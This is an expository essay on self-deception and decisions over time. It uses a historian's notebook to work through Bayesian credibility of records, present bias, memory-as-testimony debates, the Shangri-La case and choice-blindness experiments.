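# Self-deception and committed self-narratives in agents that cannot check their past or future selves

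## An agent as a series of selves, and what each can check

Self-deception means forming or keeping a false belief against one's evidence because of a motive. Philosophers disagree about most other parts of the definition, including whether the person has to intend it. The topic overlaps with what economists and decision theorists call choice over time, in which a person plans now for a later date, when she will know different things and may want different things. Writers on both topics often treat one person as a series of temporal selves, each of which is the agent at one time, with the information, preferences and powers it has then. Earlier selves leave memories, notes and decisions, and later selves act on what they find.

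In economics, Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, concluded that someone who picks the best spending plan today will generally not follow it later if she is free to reconsider, even if nothing unexpected has happened. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, describe the model that researchers later settled on, in which the person at each moment is a separate agent who acts on her current preferences, while her later selves control her later behaviour. Bénabou and Tirole (2001), in *Self-Knowledge and Self-Regulation*, made these weak-willed selves forgetful and unsure of their own abilities and tastes as well. Because the selves forget, an earlier one can mislead a later one, which allows an economic model to describe self-deception.

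### A historian and her notebook

A historian starts a two-year book project based on a large collection of letters and keeps a notebook. In the third month she writes down a decision to leave out every letter from before 1890. By the fourteenth month she has forgotten why. The early letters now look interesting, and adding them would also put off the chapter she finds hardest. She expects to be tired of the book by the last winter and to look for a reason to stop.

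She has to decide how much weight to give the old decision and what to do about the coming winter. Her evidence about the old decision consists of her memories, what she wrote, and other traces of her work, such as annotated photocopies and dated drafts. For the winter, she has only predictions and whatever arrangements she can make in advance.

### Evidence about a past self

Her confidence in any of this can be expressed as a credence, a degree of belief from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) that rises or falls with evidence. Suppose she cannot remember whether she compared one bundle of transcriptions with the original letters, and her credence that she did is 0.5. She then finds the archive's request slip for that box in a folder. She thinks there was a 0.8 chance of finding such a slip if she made the comparison, and a 0.2 chance if she did not, since she might have ordered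 the box for another purpose. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a credence, divides the probability that she made the comparison and left a slip (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4) by the total probability of a slip (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5). Her credence rises to 0.8, so she could still be wrong, and the result is only as accurate as her guesses about her own habits.

Bénabou and Tirole rank past feelings as the least reliable trace of a past self, because nobody can verify them and they are easy to distort. They cite experiments by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, in which people's reports during a painful procedure differed systematically from their judgements of it afterwards. Outcomes and circumstances are harder to forget, since a person who wants to forget them has to destroy evidence or build up excuses. Actions are the hardest to forget, because they tend to leave physical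 evidence. So the historian can learn little by asking herself how sure she felt in the third month, but she can learn more from her folders if they show that she had transcribed forty of the early letters before she dropped them.

Even a notebook is selective evidence, because a person chooses what to write in it. Bénabou and Tirole point out that the methods people use to preserve information, such as written records, rehearsal and reminders, can also keep unwelcome news from coming back to mind. If the historian tends to skip her notes on bad days, a notebook without bad days is weaker evidence than it seems that she had none. If she knows this about herself, she will give their absence less weight. For this reason, Bénabou and Tirole have their agents apply Bayes' rule to their own memories, as a sensible person would to a salesman's claims.

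Her situation is a case of imperfect recall, which means losing information one once had, including information about one's own earlier acts. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) define it formally as a situation in which the agent, at some point in the problem, cannot tell apart two histories that its earlier information would have separated. They add that the cause need not be a failure of memory, since an agent with a perfect picture of every step may still be unable to work out which step it has reached. They also allow the agent no external memory aid, such as a notebook.

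Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example shows that forgetting can cause trouble even when preferences never change. A driver sits in a bar and plans his way home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he misses both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and at an intersection he will not remember whether he has already passed one. If he has to choose one action for every intersection, he does best to drive on and take the 1. But when he reaches an intersection, he judges that he is equally likely to be at either exit, so turning off seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. He now wants to drop his plan, although he has learned nothing unexpected. Piccione and Rubinstein called this a paradox. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry replied that the considerations at the planning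 stage and at the intersection differ, but are not inconsistent. The dispute is partly about what the driver at one intersection may assume about the behaviour of his other self at the other.

If the historian tried to reconstruct every decision she no longer remembers making, the 300 entries in her notebook would take 100 hours at twenty minutes each. She would also be relying on today's judgement, which may be worse informed than the judgement she is checking. *On Defecting On Yourself*, a forum essay, argues that treating all one's past preparation as a stranger's work feels careful but systematically underestimates what the past self did. Every check also relies on something she has not checked, since even to trust the notebook she has to trust her memory of how she keeps it.

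### Present bias and the future self

The coming winter is a different sort of problem, because it has left no traces. Her best evidence is how she behaved in earlier winters. She also has a specific reason to expect trouble. Present bias means multiplying every later cost and benefit by a factor β, below 1, when comparing it with one that falls now. In the version most economists use, the value of a stream of satisfactions u, seen from time t, is

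U(t) = u(t) + β [δ u(t+1) + δ² u(t+2) + …]

where δ is an ordinary discount for each period of waiting. Setting δ to 1 leaves only the bias towards the present.

Suppose β = 0.6 and the historian must choose between a free afternoon worth 6 and a finished section worth 9 that would come a month later. Beforehand, she multiplies both values by 0.6, so the afternoon is worth 3.6 to her and the section 5.4, and she plans to work. On the day, she values the afternoon at the full 6 and the section still at 5.4, so she takes the afternoon off. Economists call this a preference reversal, and it happens even though neither option has changed and she has learned nothing new about them.

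Discounting at a constant rate cannot produce this reversal of preference. If every month of delay shrinks a reward's value by the same proportion, the ratio between the values of the two rewards stays the same however close they come. Strotz showed that, in his model, only constant-rate discounting ensures that a person who keeps re-evaluating her plan will always confirm it. Constant rates also fit badly with the impatience people show over short delays. In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) consider someone who cares 1 per cent more about today than about tomorrow. At a constant rate, she would value a year from now at 0.99 to the power 365, or about 0.026 of today. She would then care about forty times more about now than about next year, which nobody does.

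A β of 0.6 is a stronger present bias than the average in the research. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, combined 86 studies and estimated β at 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards (95 per cent confidence interval 0.643 to 0.857). At 0.750, the finished section would be worth 6.75 on the day, and the historian would stay at her desk. She abandons her plan only if β is below 6/9, about 0.67. When the options are closer in value, a weaker bias can reverse the choice. O'Donoghue and Rabin use the example of seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. In February nearly everyone would choose the seven hours, but on the morning of 1 April most people are apt to put the work off. With δ at 1, any β below 7/8 produces the delay.

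The weak bias for money needs careful interpretation, because present bias applies to when people enjoy or suffer things, and a payment today need not mean enjoyment today. O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that someone who can save and borrow should take whichever stream of payments is worth more, so experiments with money alone may reveal little about her patience.

### Commitment and equilibrium

Someone who does not foresee the reversal will keep planning to work and keep taking the afternoon off. The historian foresees it, and Strotz described two things she can do. She can bind her later self by removing options or attaching a penalty to them, for example by signing a publisher's contract that cuts her fee if the manuscript is late. Or she can choose the best plan that her later self will carry out, perhaps a shorter book.

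The contract is a commitment, meaning a decision intended to settle what a later self does. A commitment is held in place by a penalty, an outside arrangement or the later self's respect for it. Her line about the letters before 1890 was also a commitment, but only her later self's respect holds it in place. Outside arrangements are firmer, though she cannot be sure of them either, since a publisher may grant an extension if she asks. An apparent commitment does not always show self-knowledge. People who buy snacks in small packets may be guarding against their later appetite, but O'Donoghue and Rabin note that they may just keep wrongly predicting that they will not want more.

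If each self chooses for itself while guessing what the others will do, the result is naturally described as an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each temporal self, in which no self gains by changing only its own. An equilibrium can still be a poor outcome. Suppose the historian files letters either by date or by correspondent, and months later looks for them without remembering which system she used. Filing and searching by correspondent is worth 3, doing both by date is worth 2, and a mismatch is worth 0. Once she is in the habit of using dates, neither the self who files nor the self who searches has a reason to switch alone, because each expects the other to use dates. They therefore keep getting 2, although both would prefer 3.

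Piccione and Rubinstein's example of this structure depends on their ban on external aids. A label on the filing cabinet would solve the historian's problem if her later self read it and believed it. A label helps less when one self has a motive to slant what it passes on. In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole model self-deception through memory as a game of communication between one person's selves, and find that the game typically has several equilibria.

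### Four kinds of belief

An agent can be wrong about itself without deceiving itself, and a belief that looks like self-deception can turn out to be true, so it helps to distinguish four cases.

A plain false belief has no motive behind it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), Sam mishears the weather forecast and tells Joan that the day will be sunny. Both now believe something false, but nobody wanted them to. A historian who misreads a 7 as a 1 in her own handwriting makes the same kind of error, which better light would fix.

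A motivated false belief survives because of what the person wants or fears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Allison, who believes that her daughter has no learning difficulties although most of her evidence suggests otherwise. Her wish or anxiety affects how she reads that evidence. One family of views counts this as self-deception even if Allison never set out to fool herself. The historian would be in Allison's position if she kept believing the book was nearly done while her page counts showed it half finished.

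In deliberate self-deception, a person acts in order to make her later self believe something she now thinks is false. For example, an official who has broken the law destroys the records and writes false diary entries and emails, expecting to forget within months what she did. When investigators come a year later, she reads the entries and sincerely believes that she was not involved. Her plan depends largely on forgetting, and philosophers dispute whether a person could deliberately deceive herself without it, since a trick one knows about seems bound to fail.

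Finally, some beliefs become true because someone holds them. Bénabou and Tirole describe a person who expects to give in to temptation sooner or later, so sees no point in resisting and gives in straight away. Suppose finishing the book is worth 10 to the historian later, the effort of this month's work counts as 3 against it now, and β is still 0.6. She works if 0.6 × 10 × p is more than 3, where p is her credence that she will finish if she keeps going, so she needs p above 0.5. If p is 0.7, the prospect is worth 4.2 and she carries on, but if p is 0.4, it is worth only 2.4, so she stops and the book is never finished. Her pessimism then proves correct, although she might have finished had she been more hopeful.

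These cases differ in how the belief arose and whether it is true, so one belief can fit more than one of them over time. Suppose the historian writes in her notebook that she always finishes what she starts. She thinks this is false as she writes it, but hopes to believe it by winter. If she does believe it by then, and finishes the book because of that belief, she will have deceived herself about her past record but been right to expect that she would finish the book.

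### Three questions

The historian's position raises three questions that apply to any agent acting over time on incomplete records. Can the agent rely on its past self's judgement when it knows the decision but has lost the reasons? Can it choose to deceive itself, given what it now knows? And if it can, what limits the deception: the agent's own beliefs, its self-image and the drawbacks it would face, or events, other people and arrangements it made beforehand?

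## How far to believe what a past self remembered or wrote down

Before the historian can decide whether to keep an old decision, she needs to know how far to believe her records of what happened. Suppose every month she compares a sample of her transcriptions with the original letters, and makes an entry in her notebook only if she finds serious errors. A year later, she finds no entry for the fifth month. Either the sample had no serious errors, or it had some and she didn't record them.

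### The credibility of a record

In Bénabou and Tirole's model of self-deception, an agent receives either bad news or no news, and no news counts as good news. The agent can forget bad news but never invents it, so a later self who remembers bad news can believe it. A later self who remembers none has to consider how often she would have forgotten bad news if she had received it.

Let q be the chance that a month was clean, as the historian would judge it before opening the notebook, and let d be the rate at which she hides bad news. A clean month always leaves a blank page, so the probability of a clean month with a blank page is simply q. A month with errors has probability 1 − q, and it leaves a blank page only if she hid the errors, which gives (1 − q)d. The total probability of a blank page is therefore q + (1 − q)d. Bayes' rule divides the probability of an honest blank page by this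 total, and the result is the credibility of the record:

r = q / (q + (1 − q)d)

With q = 0.6, she can expect 60 clean months in every 100 and 40 with errors. If she hides bad news at a rate of 0.1, she leaves out 4 of the 40, so 60 of the 64 blank pages are honest and r is about 0.94. At a rate of 0.5, there are 80 blank pages and r falls to 0.75. If she hides all bad news, all 100 pages are blank and r is 0.6, which is what she believed before she opened the notebook, so she has learned nothing from it.

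The d in her calculation is only her estimate of how often she hides an error. If she puts it at 0.1 when it is really 0.5, she will have a credence of 0.94 in each blank page, although only three in four are honest. Bénabou and Tirole assume that the later self knows the true rate, which prevents their agent from fooling herself in the same direction every time. If the historian knows that the rate is 0.5, she gives each of the 80 blank pages a credence of 0.75. This is 0.75 too high for each of the 20 months with hidden errors and 0.25 too low for each of the 60 clean months. Both add up to 15, so her mistakes cancel out on average, but her habit still makes the clean months less credible. Bénabou and Tirole concede that real people probably make less allowance for their selective memories than the model assumes.

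The historian may not be able to tell from memory whether she hid anything. Bénabou and Tirole point out that people may remember what they did without remembering why. She might recall going out to dinner on the evening when she would normally have written up her check. Unless she also recalls how much she wanted to go, she cannot tell whether she was avoiding the notebook. Her motive affects how often she hides bad news, but the formula requires only that rate.

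### Honest mistakes

Records also go wrong without any motive. Suppose she hides bad news at a rate of 0.1 and forgets to write up a fifth of the errors she meant to record. Of the 40 bad months, she hides 4 and forgets about 7 of the other 36. The share of bad news that goes missing is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. Substituting this for d lowers the credibility from 0.94 to about 0.84.

Honest mistakes can also produce false bad news, a possibility Bénabou and Tirole rule out by assumption. The historian might misread a date while checking and log an error that was never there. If she does this in 5 per cent of her 60 clean months, her log will contain 3 false entries and about 29 true ones from bad months. Her credence in an entry of bad news should then be about 0.91 instead of 1. Human memory can add false content in this way too, because remembering is partly constructive. Research on constructive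 remembering has intensified a dispute over whether remembering an event requires a stored trace of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on memory.

A single blank page looks the same whether she forgot the errors or hid them, but a whole notebook may help her tell which is more likely. Forgetfulness should affect dull entries as much as painful ones. If she has recorded every train fare and left out only the bad checks, she has reason to set d higher.

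### Memory as testimony

The formula treats a blank page like any other evidence about the past. Philosophers disagree about whether a person should treat her own memory the same way. Barnett, in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, imagines a detective who examines his clues and concludes that Professor Plum committed a murder. When the detective later reports this to the chief of police, he isn't thinking about the clues, but they are still his reasons for believing it. The chief has never seen the clues, so his reasons for believing the report are that the detective made it and seems reliable. Years later, the detective has forgotten the case entirely and finds his conclusion in a lost diary. Barnett holds that he is now in the chief's position and should treat the diary entry as he would treat another person's word.

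According to what Barnett calls the diary model, ordinary remembering works this way too. A person first notices that she seems to remember something, then uses what she knows about her memory to decide whether to believe it. Barnett traces the model back to Descartes and lists Roderick Chisholm, Richard Feldman and John Pollock among its recent supporters. According to the rival view, preservativism, a belief held in memory keeps its original justification, whether good or bad. Tyler Burge defends this view, and Barnett reads him as extending it to testimony, so that a listener can inherit a speaker's justification along with the belief. Barnett accepts preservativism for memory but rejects it for testimony.

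Barnett imagines a woman who is told one thing by Sherlock and another by Clouseau. Sherlock has good reasons and Clouseau has bad ones, but she has no evidence that either is more reliable. It would be irrational for her to believe one and doubt the other, so what she ought to believe cannot depend on reasons that only her sources have. Barnett thinks the same is true of two of her old diary entries if she reads the conclusions but not the reasons written beside them, even though any bad reasoning was her own.

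Barnett thinks memory differs from a diary because the reasons are still available to the person remembering. Suppose she formed one belief on Monday for good reasons and another on Tuesday for bad ones, and by Wednesday has forgotten nothing. She can recall her bad reasons for Tuesday's belief and drop it. Monday's belief can therefore be justified while Tuesday's is not, but on the diary model she would have to treat them alike. Barnett adds that people hold most of their beliefs while thinking about something else. Someone knows a close friend's name all day but has an impression of remembering it only when somebody asks, so that impression can hardly be her reason for believing it.

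Weatherson (2015) agrees in *Memory, Belief and Time* that memory can preserve evidence, but doubts that the Monday and Tuesday case proves it. A supporter of the diary model could reply that a judgement adds nothing to the evidence behind it as long as the person still has that evidence. Tuesday's bad reasons would then count against Tuesday's belief on either view.

Weatherson puts more weight on a regress, which he takes from Matthias Steup. Suppose a person may rely on a memory only if she has reason to think her memory is reliable. Her reasons would have to come from its past record or from what she has learned about how people remember, and she needs memory to know either, so she could never meet the requirement. The regress counts against this requirement, but not against a milder version of the diary model, which lets her accept an apparent memory unless she has reason to doubt it.

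Weatherson borrows an argument from Burge against the milder version. A mathematician proves a new result using a theorem that he remembers but does not prove again. Most people would say that he knows the result a priori, meaning without evidence from experience. If his memory were testimony, one step of the proof would be that he seems to remember the theorem, which is an ordinary fact about his mind that day. Hardly any long proof would then give a priori knowledge, since nobody can hold all the steps in mind at once. The argument depends on the distinction between a priori and other knowledge, which some philosophers think is too weak to support much of an argument.

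None of this gives the historian a reason to treat her notebook as anything but testimony, unless it is effectively part of her mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers made that kind of claim about Otto, who has severe memory loss and looks up in a notebook what other people would remember. In Barnett's version, Otto has written down a museum's address and the name of the person who gave it to him. Barnett doubts that Otto believes the address before he looks it up, but accepts that if Otto does, his reason is what that person told him, as it would be for someone with an ordinary memory. The historian opens her notebook only once every few months, so she is more like the detective with his lost diary than like Otto.

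### Forgotten evidence

Barnett concentrates on cases in which the person still has her reasons somewhere in memory. He leaves open what to say when she has forgotten them, though he thinks the diary model may contain part of the answer. This second case matters most to the historian, who has forgotten why she left out the letters from before 1890.

In Gilbert Harman's example, as Weatherson retells it, a woman called Karen draws a conclusion from evidence that supports it but is misleading. She forgets the evidence and keeps the conclusion. Later she learns something that would show her that the evidence was misleading, but she no longer knows that her conclusion depended on it, so she still believes the conclusion. Harman thinks her belief is not irrational, contrary to many people's first reaction, because people can't be expected to keep track of the evidence for everything they believe.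 He concludes that Karen may trust her memory unless she has a special reason not to.

The historian could easily end up in Karen's position. Suppose she dropped the early letters because a catalogue listed them as forgeries, and a year later she learns that the cataloguer was incompetent. She would reopen the question at once if she remembered her reason, but she has forgotten it and may never connect the news with the letters.

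The example is a problem for a simple form of preservativism. If Karen's belief still has its original justification, the new information ought to destroy that justification, even though she has no way of noticing. Saying that she now relies on a general trust in her memory avoids this problem, but it would also mean that someone who reached a conclusion carelessly could forget how she reached it and then hold it rationally. Weatherson describes this as a worry about laundering, since a belief should not become rational just because time has passed. He notes that Karen is easier to excuse than a careless thinker because she made no mistake originally, but he has no firm view on whether the two cases should be treated alike.

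The formula suggests a partial solution for a person who knows roughly how reliable her past judgements have been. If seven in ten of the conclusions she reached in the archive have held up, then another such conclusion whose reasoning she has forgotten deserves a credence of about 0.7, however good or bad that reasoning was. This method treats the old belief as testimony, and it does not show which three of the ten were careless.

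### Views on which only the present self counts

Some philosophers hold that every case should be treated this way, since only a person's present situation can determine what she ought to believe. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden argues that what a person ought to believe at a time does not depend directly on what she believed at other times, and that her information about her own past or future beliefs plays the same role as her information about other people's beliefs.

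Hedden sees no need for a special rule about agreeing with oneself, though he admits that this sounds wrong at first. A physicist who changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics three times in a day, without new evidence, seems irrational, while a conference hall full of physicists who disagree about the same question does not. Hedden explains the difference without such a rule. The physicists at the conference have different evidence, while the changeable physicist had the same evidence all day. On Hedden's view, the physicists at the conference ought to agree too if they shared all their evidence.

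Hedden supports the principles with a story about teletransportation. A machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and builds two exact copies, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the woman. Hedden argues that we can know what the Los Angeles copy should believe without settling this, because her present evidence is enough. A rule that ties a person's beliefs to her own earlier ones would make the answer depend on whether the copy is the same person as the woman in New York. He also argues that being rational means believing what is sensible from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present mental state.

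The rule that he most wants to replace is conditionalization, which is the usual account of how to revise credences over time. If P₀ is a person's credence before she learns E, and P₁ her credence afterwards, the rule is

P₁(H) = P₀(H | E)

Under conditionalization, her new credence in H after learning E should equal her old credence in H given E. Hedden thinks she should instead consider only what her present evidence supports. The forum post *person moments make sense of anthropics* similarly treats a past self's beliefs as "just another source of information".

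Hedden's and Barnett's views are closer than they may seem. Hedden allows the past to matter through its effects on a person's present mental state, which includes the clues she has stored in memory. So when she has forgotten nothing, both can say that the clues still support her belief. They disagree only when the past has not affected her present mental state, or when that state would be the same whatever had happened.

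Weatherson rejects restricting evidence to the present. He knows that the Chicago White Sox won the 2005 World Series, although he did not see it and cannot remember learning it. In his view, the fact has been part of his evidence since 2005, so he can reason directly from it without first considering how things now seem to him. He allows that a good reason to distrust his memory would remove the fact from his evidence, so the dispute depends on what counts as a good reason.

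### Shangri-La

Frank Arntzenius published the standard test case in 2003. A traveller wants to enter Shangri-La, and the guardians toss a fair coin to choose her route. She goes by the mountains if it lands heads and by the sea if it lands tails. If she comes by the mountains, she keeps her memory of the journey, but if she comes by the sea, the guardians replace it with a memory of the mountains. They explain all this beforehand, and she believes them.

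If the coin lands heads, the traveller takes the mountain path and can see where she is, so her credence in heads is 1. When she arrives, the guardians leave her memories unchanged. Arntzenius held that her credence in heads should now be 1/2, because she would have the same memories whichever way she had come. Sarah Moss, whom Weatherson quotes, agrees that the traveller can no longer trust her apparent memory.

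The credibility formula gives the same number. The chance that she came by the mountains is q = 0.5, and every traveller who came by the sea loses the memory of it, so d = 1. Then r = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5. She has no better evidence about her route than a companion who slept through the journey and knows only that someone tossed a fair coin.

Conditionalization cannot produce this answer, because it can never lower a credence that has reached 1. The rule would leave her certain. The case also counts against the principle that a person should adopt now the credence she expects to have later, since she is right to be certain while on the path, even though she expects her credence to fall to 1/2.

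The blog post *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains* defends the opposite verdict, that a traveller who came by the mountains should stay confident that she did, even though the sea route would have left her with the same evidence. This has some appeal, since she saw the path, nobody interfered with her, and her belief is true. The sequel, *What if I went by the Sea?*, restates the verdict and adds that the case of a traveller who came by the sea depends on exactly what the guardians replace.

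Staying certain is hard to defend as advice, though. A traveller who came by the sea would also believe she had seen the mountains, and she would follow the advice just as confidently. If everyone who arrives bets that they came by the mountains, about half will lose.

So tampering that never took place can still make a record untrustworthy. The traveller's memory is weak evidence of her route because she was as likely to go by sea as by the mountains, and the sea route would certainly have left her with the same memory. It would be much stronger evidence if either the sea route or the memory replacement were unlikely. If the guardians replaced the memories of only one sea traveller in a hundred, r would be 0.5 / 0.505, or about 0.99. If they replaced the memories of every sea traveller but the coin sent 99 per cent of travellers by the mountains, r would again be 0.99. The mere possibility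 of tampering, with nothing to suggest that it happened, barely lowers her credence.

Weatherson agrees that the traveller cannot rely on her memory, because the guardians' announcement gives her a positive reason to doubt it. He changes the story to show that a more distant possibility should not have the same effect. The guardians now ask each visitor to choose between Vegemite and Marmite, two yeast spreads. Those who choose Vegemite go by the mountains, while the coin toss decides the route for those who choose Marmite. The guardians later give anyone who went by the sea false memories of having always preferred Vegemite and come by the mountains. Sati chose Vegemite and remembers it correctly. Joe chose Marmite, went by the sea and now has memories just like hers.

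If only present appearances count, Sati and Joe have the same evidence and should believe the same things. Weatherson finds this implausible. He thinks Sati knows which spread she chose and therefore knows the guardians had no reason to alter her memory. In his view, she does not first need to work out that tampering was improbable, because what she already knows makes it improbable.

Whether this is convincing depends partly on how many visitors choose Marmite, which his story leaves out. Suppose half do. Then in every 100 arrivals, 50 remember Vegemite correctly, 25 remember Marmite, and 25 have a false memory of Vegemite, so a third of the 75 who remember Vegemite are wrong. If Sati learned these figures, it would seem rash for her to ignore them because she remembers her choice, since Joe would say the same. If only one visitor in a thousand chose Marmite, about 1 in 2,000 of those who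 remember Vegemite would be wrong, and Weatherson's answer would hardly differ from the formula's.

The historian needs some idea of how often her colleague alters notes, and whether notes he had altered would look like these, because the mere fact that he could have altered them is not enough. She can then compare the risk with the effort of checking. Suppose repeating a month's check takes 3 hours, missed errors would add 10 hours of work later, and r is the probability that the notes are right. Repeating the check is worthwhile only when (1 − r) × 10 is more than 3, which means r is below 0.7. At 0.75 she should leave the page alone. *On Defecting On Yourself* compares constant rechecking with testing every meal for poison, where each test takes little effort but a lifetime of them takes a great deal.

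### Making a record worth more

Weatherson's discussion of Shangri-La includes a friend who watches the journey on a distant screen, through a camera hidden in the traveller's glasses. The guardians cannot alter her memory, so she can be sure of the route when the traveller cannot. A second trace helps because whatever spoiled the first may not have affected it. Suppose the historian's assistant keeps a separate log of the monthly checks and, independently of the historian, also leaves out half the bad months. Two blank pages for the same month then have a credibility of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25), or about 0.86, compared with 0.75 for one. If the assistant copies the notebook instead, the figure stays at 0.75.

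Notes that give reasons as well as conclusions also let a later self judge those reasons. With only the conclusion, the historian can only estimate how reliable she used to be. If she had written "left out, catalogue lists them as forgeries", she could judge the reason herself and see why the news about the cataloguer mattered. She could also tell a careful decision from a careless one, which someone reading two bare diary entries cannot do. Written reasons are still testimony, and a past self who wanted to mislead could have made them up, but it is harder to invent a reason that fits the catalogue, the letters and the dates.

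Records made by someone with nothing to gain from slanting them have a low d. The archive's staff fill in a request slip for every box, whether or not the historian's work is going well, so a missing slip is good evidence that she never ordered the box. She can lower d for her own notes by changing her habits. Bénabou and Tirole quote Charles Darwin, who made it a rule to write down any fact that contradicted his results "without fail and at once", because he had found that such facts slipped from his memory more easily than favourable ones. If the historian adopted his rule and her rate of hiding bad news fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the credibility of a blank page would rise from 0.75 to 0.94, provided her later self knew she had kept to the rule.

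## How well people and language models know what they did earlier

How far a record can be trusted depends on how often bad news is left out of it, and so far historians have had to guess that rate. Psychologists have measured something close to it by secretly changing people's choices and by asking people to repeat decisions they made a few minutes earlier.

### Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph that the person had just turned down, then asked why they had chosen it. People objected on the spot to 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13 per cent. Including everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed something raised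 the figure to 26 per cent at most. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and some had as long as they wanted. Unlimited time helped a little, but even then people immediately noticed no more than 27 per cent of the swaps between quite different faces. Overall, they did no better with dissimilar faces than with similar ones.

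The participants' explanations are more troubling for anyone who relies on her own account of an old decision. Three raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap scored them for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between explanations of real choices and swapped ones. Some people praised a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the substituted face was solemn, so they had kept some trace of the first decision.

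Each person explained three real choices and three swapped ones, so before hearing an explanation, a listener should put the probability that the choice was real at 0.5. After hearing it, and knowing only that the speaker had not objected, the listener should raise that probability to about 0.53.

Later studies found higher rates of detection, although the rates vary widely. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people caught 34 per cent of swaps between neutral faces but only 18 per cent between sad ones. The 87 adolescents in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* noticed about a tenth of the swaps at once, but over half when the experimenters asked them later. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, people detected 19 per cent of 238 swaps in their decisions about identifying people immediately,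 and 61 per cent at some point. In Wu (2026), people compared unfamiliar pieces of text and missed 91 per cent of the swaps.

### Noticing a swap and saying nothing

The gap between immediate and later detection may arise because people notice a swap and keep quiet, or because they work out what happened only when somebody asks. To try to find out which, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 64 people make thirty choices, eight of which were swapped, using a computer screen instead of a card trick. After each choice, the participants looked at a picture for five seconds before explaining their choice, while an eye tracker measured their pupils, which tend to widen when a person is surprised. At the end, the experimenters told the participants about the swaps and asked them to find the swapped pairs on a sheet showing all thirty.

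In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs. They objected to 56 per cent of the swaps at the time, and at the end they picked out 83 per cent of the swaps they had not objected to. They wrongly picked about 3 per cent of the unswapped pairs. Ten people had never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One participant exclaimed at the first two swaps that this was not the picture they had chosen, then calmly gave reasons for choosing it.

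The second experiment used black-and-white faces, as in 2005, and the evidence is weaker. The 23 participants reported 60 per cent of the swaps, but later picked out only 29 per cent of those they had not reported. Grassi and colleagues pool the two experiments and estimate that people had noticed 65.5 per cent of the unreported swaps (135 of 206), but 115 of those 135 come from the first experiment, which used colour photographs.

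For faces, the end-of-session test is also a poor measure of what people noticed earlier. Participants picked out only 53 per cent of the swaps they had openly objected to, so they must have forgotten many that they noticed. They also wrongly picked about 9 per cent of the unswapped pairs. If people remember swaps they noticed quietly as well as those they objected to, and pick out unnoticed swaps at the same 9 per cent rate, then picking out 29 per cent of the swaps they let pass implies that they had noticed a little under half of them. Some choice blindness would remain, though much less than the 2005 figures suggest.

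The pupil measurements suggest that some people notice a swap without saying so, but they don't prove it. Pupils widened after a swap whether or not the person objected. With faces, they widened even when the person neither objected nor identified the swap later. Grassi and colleagues take this as a sign of surprise, but an earlier eye-tracking study found the same widening and attributed it to mental effort by people unaware of the change. The end-of-session test is indirect too, because a participant who remembers her choice can work out afterwards that the picture was wrong. People may also find it harder to doubt a card trick than a computer, which they know can go wrong.

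In three experiments reported in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) gave participants hints about the experimenter's competence. Participants reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. This makes sense for someone unsure of her own memory, because a careful experimenter's card is better evidence of her choice than a careless one's. Politeness could also explain the result, since accusing a competent stranger of a mistake is awkward.

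Someone who notices that a choice was switched but doesn't record it can mislead their later self as much as someone who never noticed. Suppose the historian's assistant types up her list of letters to include and adds one that she rejected. The historian finds it odd, assumes she made a mistake, and writes a note explaining why the letter belongs in the book. A year later she has only the note, which gives a good reason for a choice she never made, and by then she may agree with it. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, describe earlier findings that people can come to prefer the substituted option within seconds. Grassi and colleagues suspect that such people knowingly changed their minds and later forgot some of the details.

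### Repeated checking

Repeatedly checking something can make people trust their memory of it less. In Marcel van den Hout and Merel Kindt's 2003 study, *Repeated checking causes memory distrust*, healthy volunteers repeatedly turned the rings of a simulated gas stove on and off and checked them, while a comparison group checked simulated light bulbs instead. Everyone then checked the stove one last time and answered questions about that final check. The volunteers who had repeatedly checked the stove remembered the final check about as accurately as the others, but less vividly and in less detail, and they trusted their memories less. Adam Radomsky and colleagues found the same loss of confidence in 2006 with a real kitchen stove.

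Van den Hout and Kindt argue that repetition makes a check familiar, so the person stops attending to how things look and sound. Her memory of the twentieth check is fainter than her memory of the first and easy to confuse with the other nineteen. She can still answer correctly that the left-hand ring was off, but she has little sense of having seen it. If she takes vividness as a sign of accuracy, she concludes that her memory is bad and checks again, which makes the next memory even fainter.

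A person who looks at a stove can see whether it is on. If she looks again a minute later, she learns almost nothing new, because the stove has hardly had time to change. She also has one more similar memory to sort through when she is on the train and tries to remember her last check.

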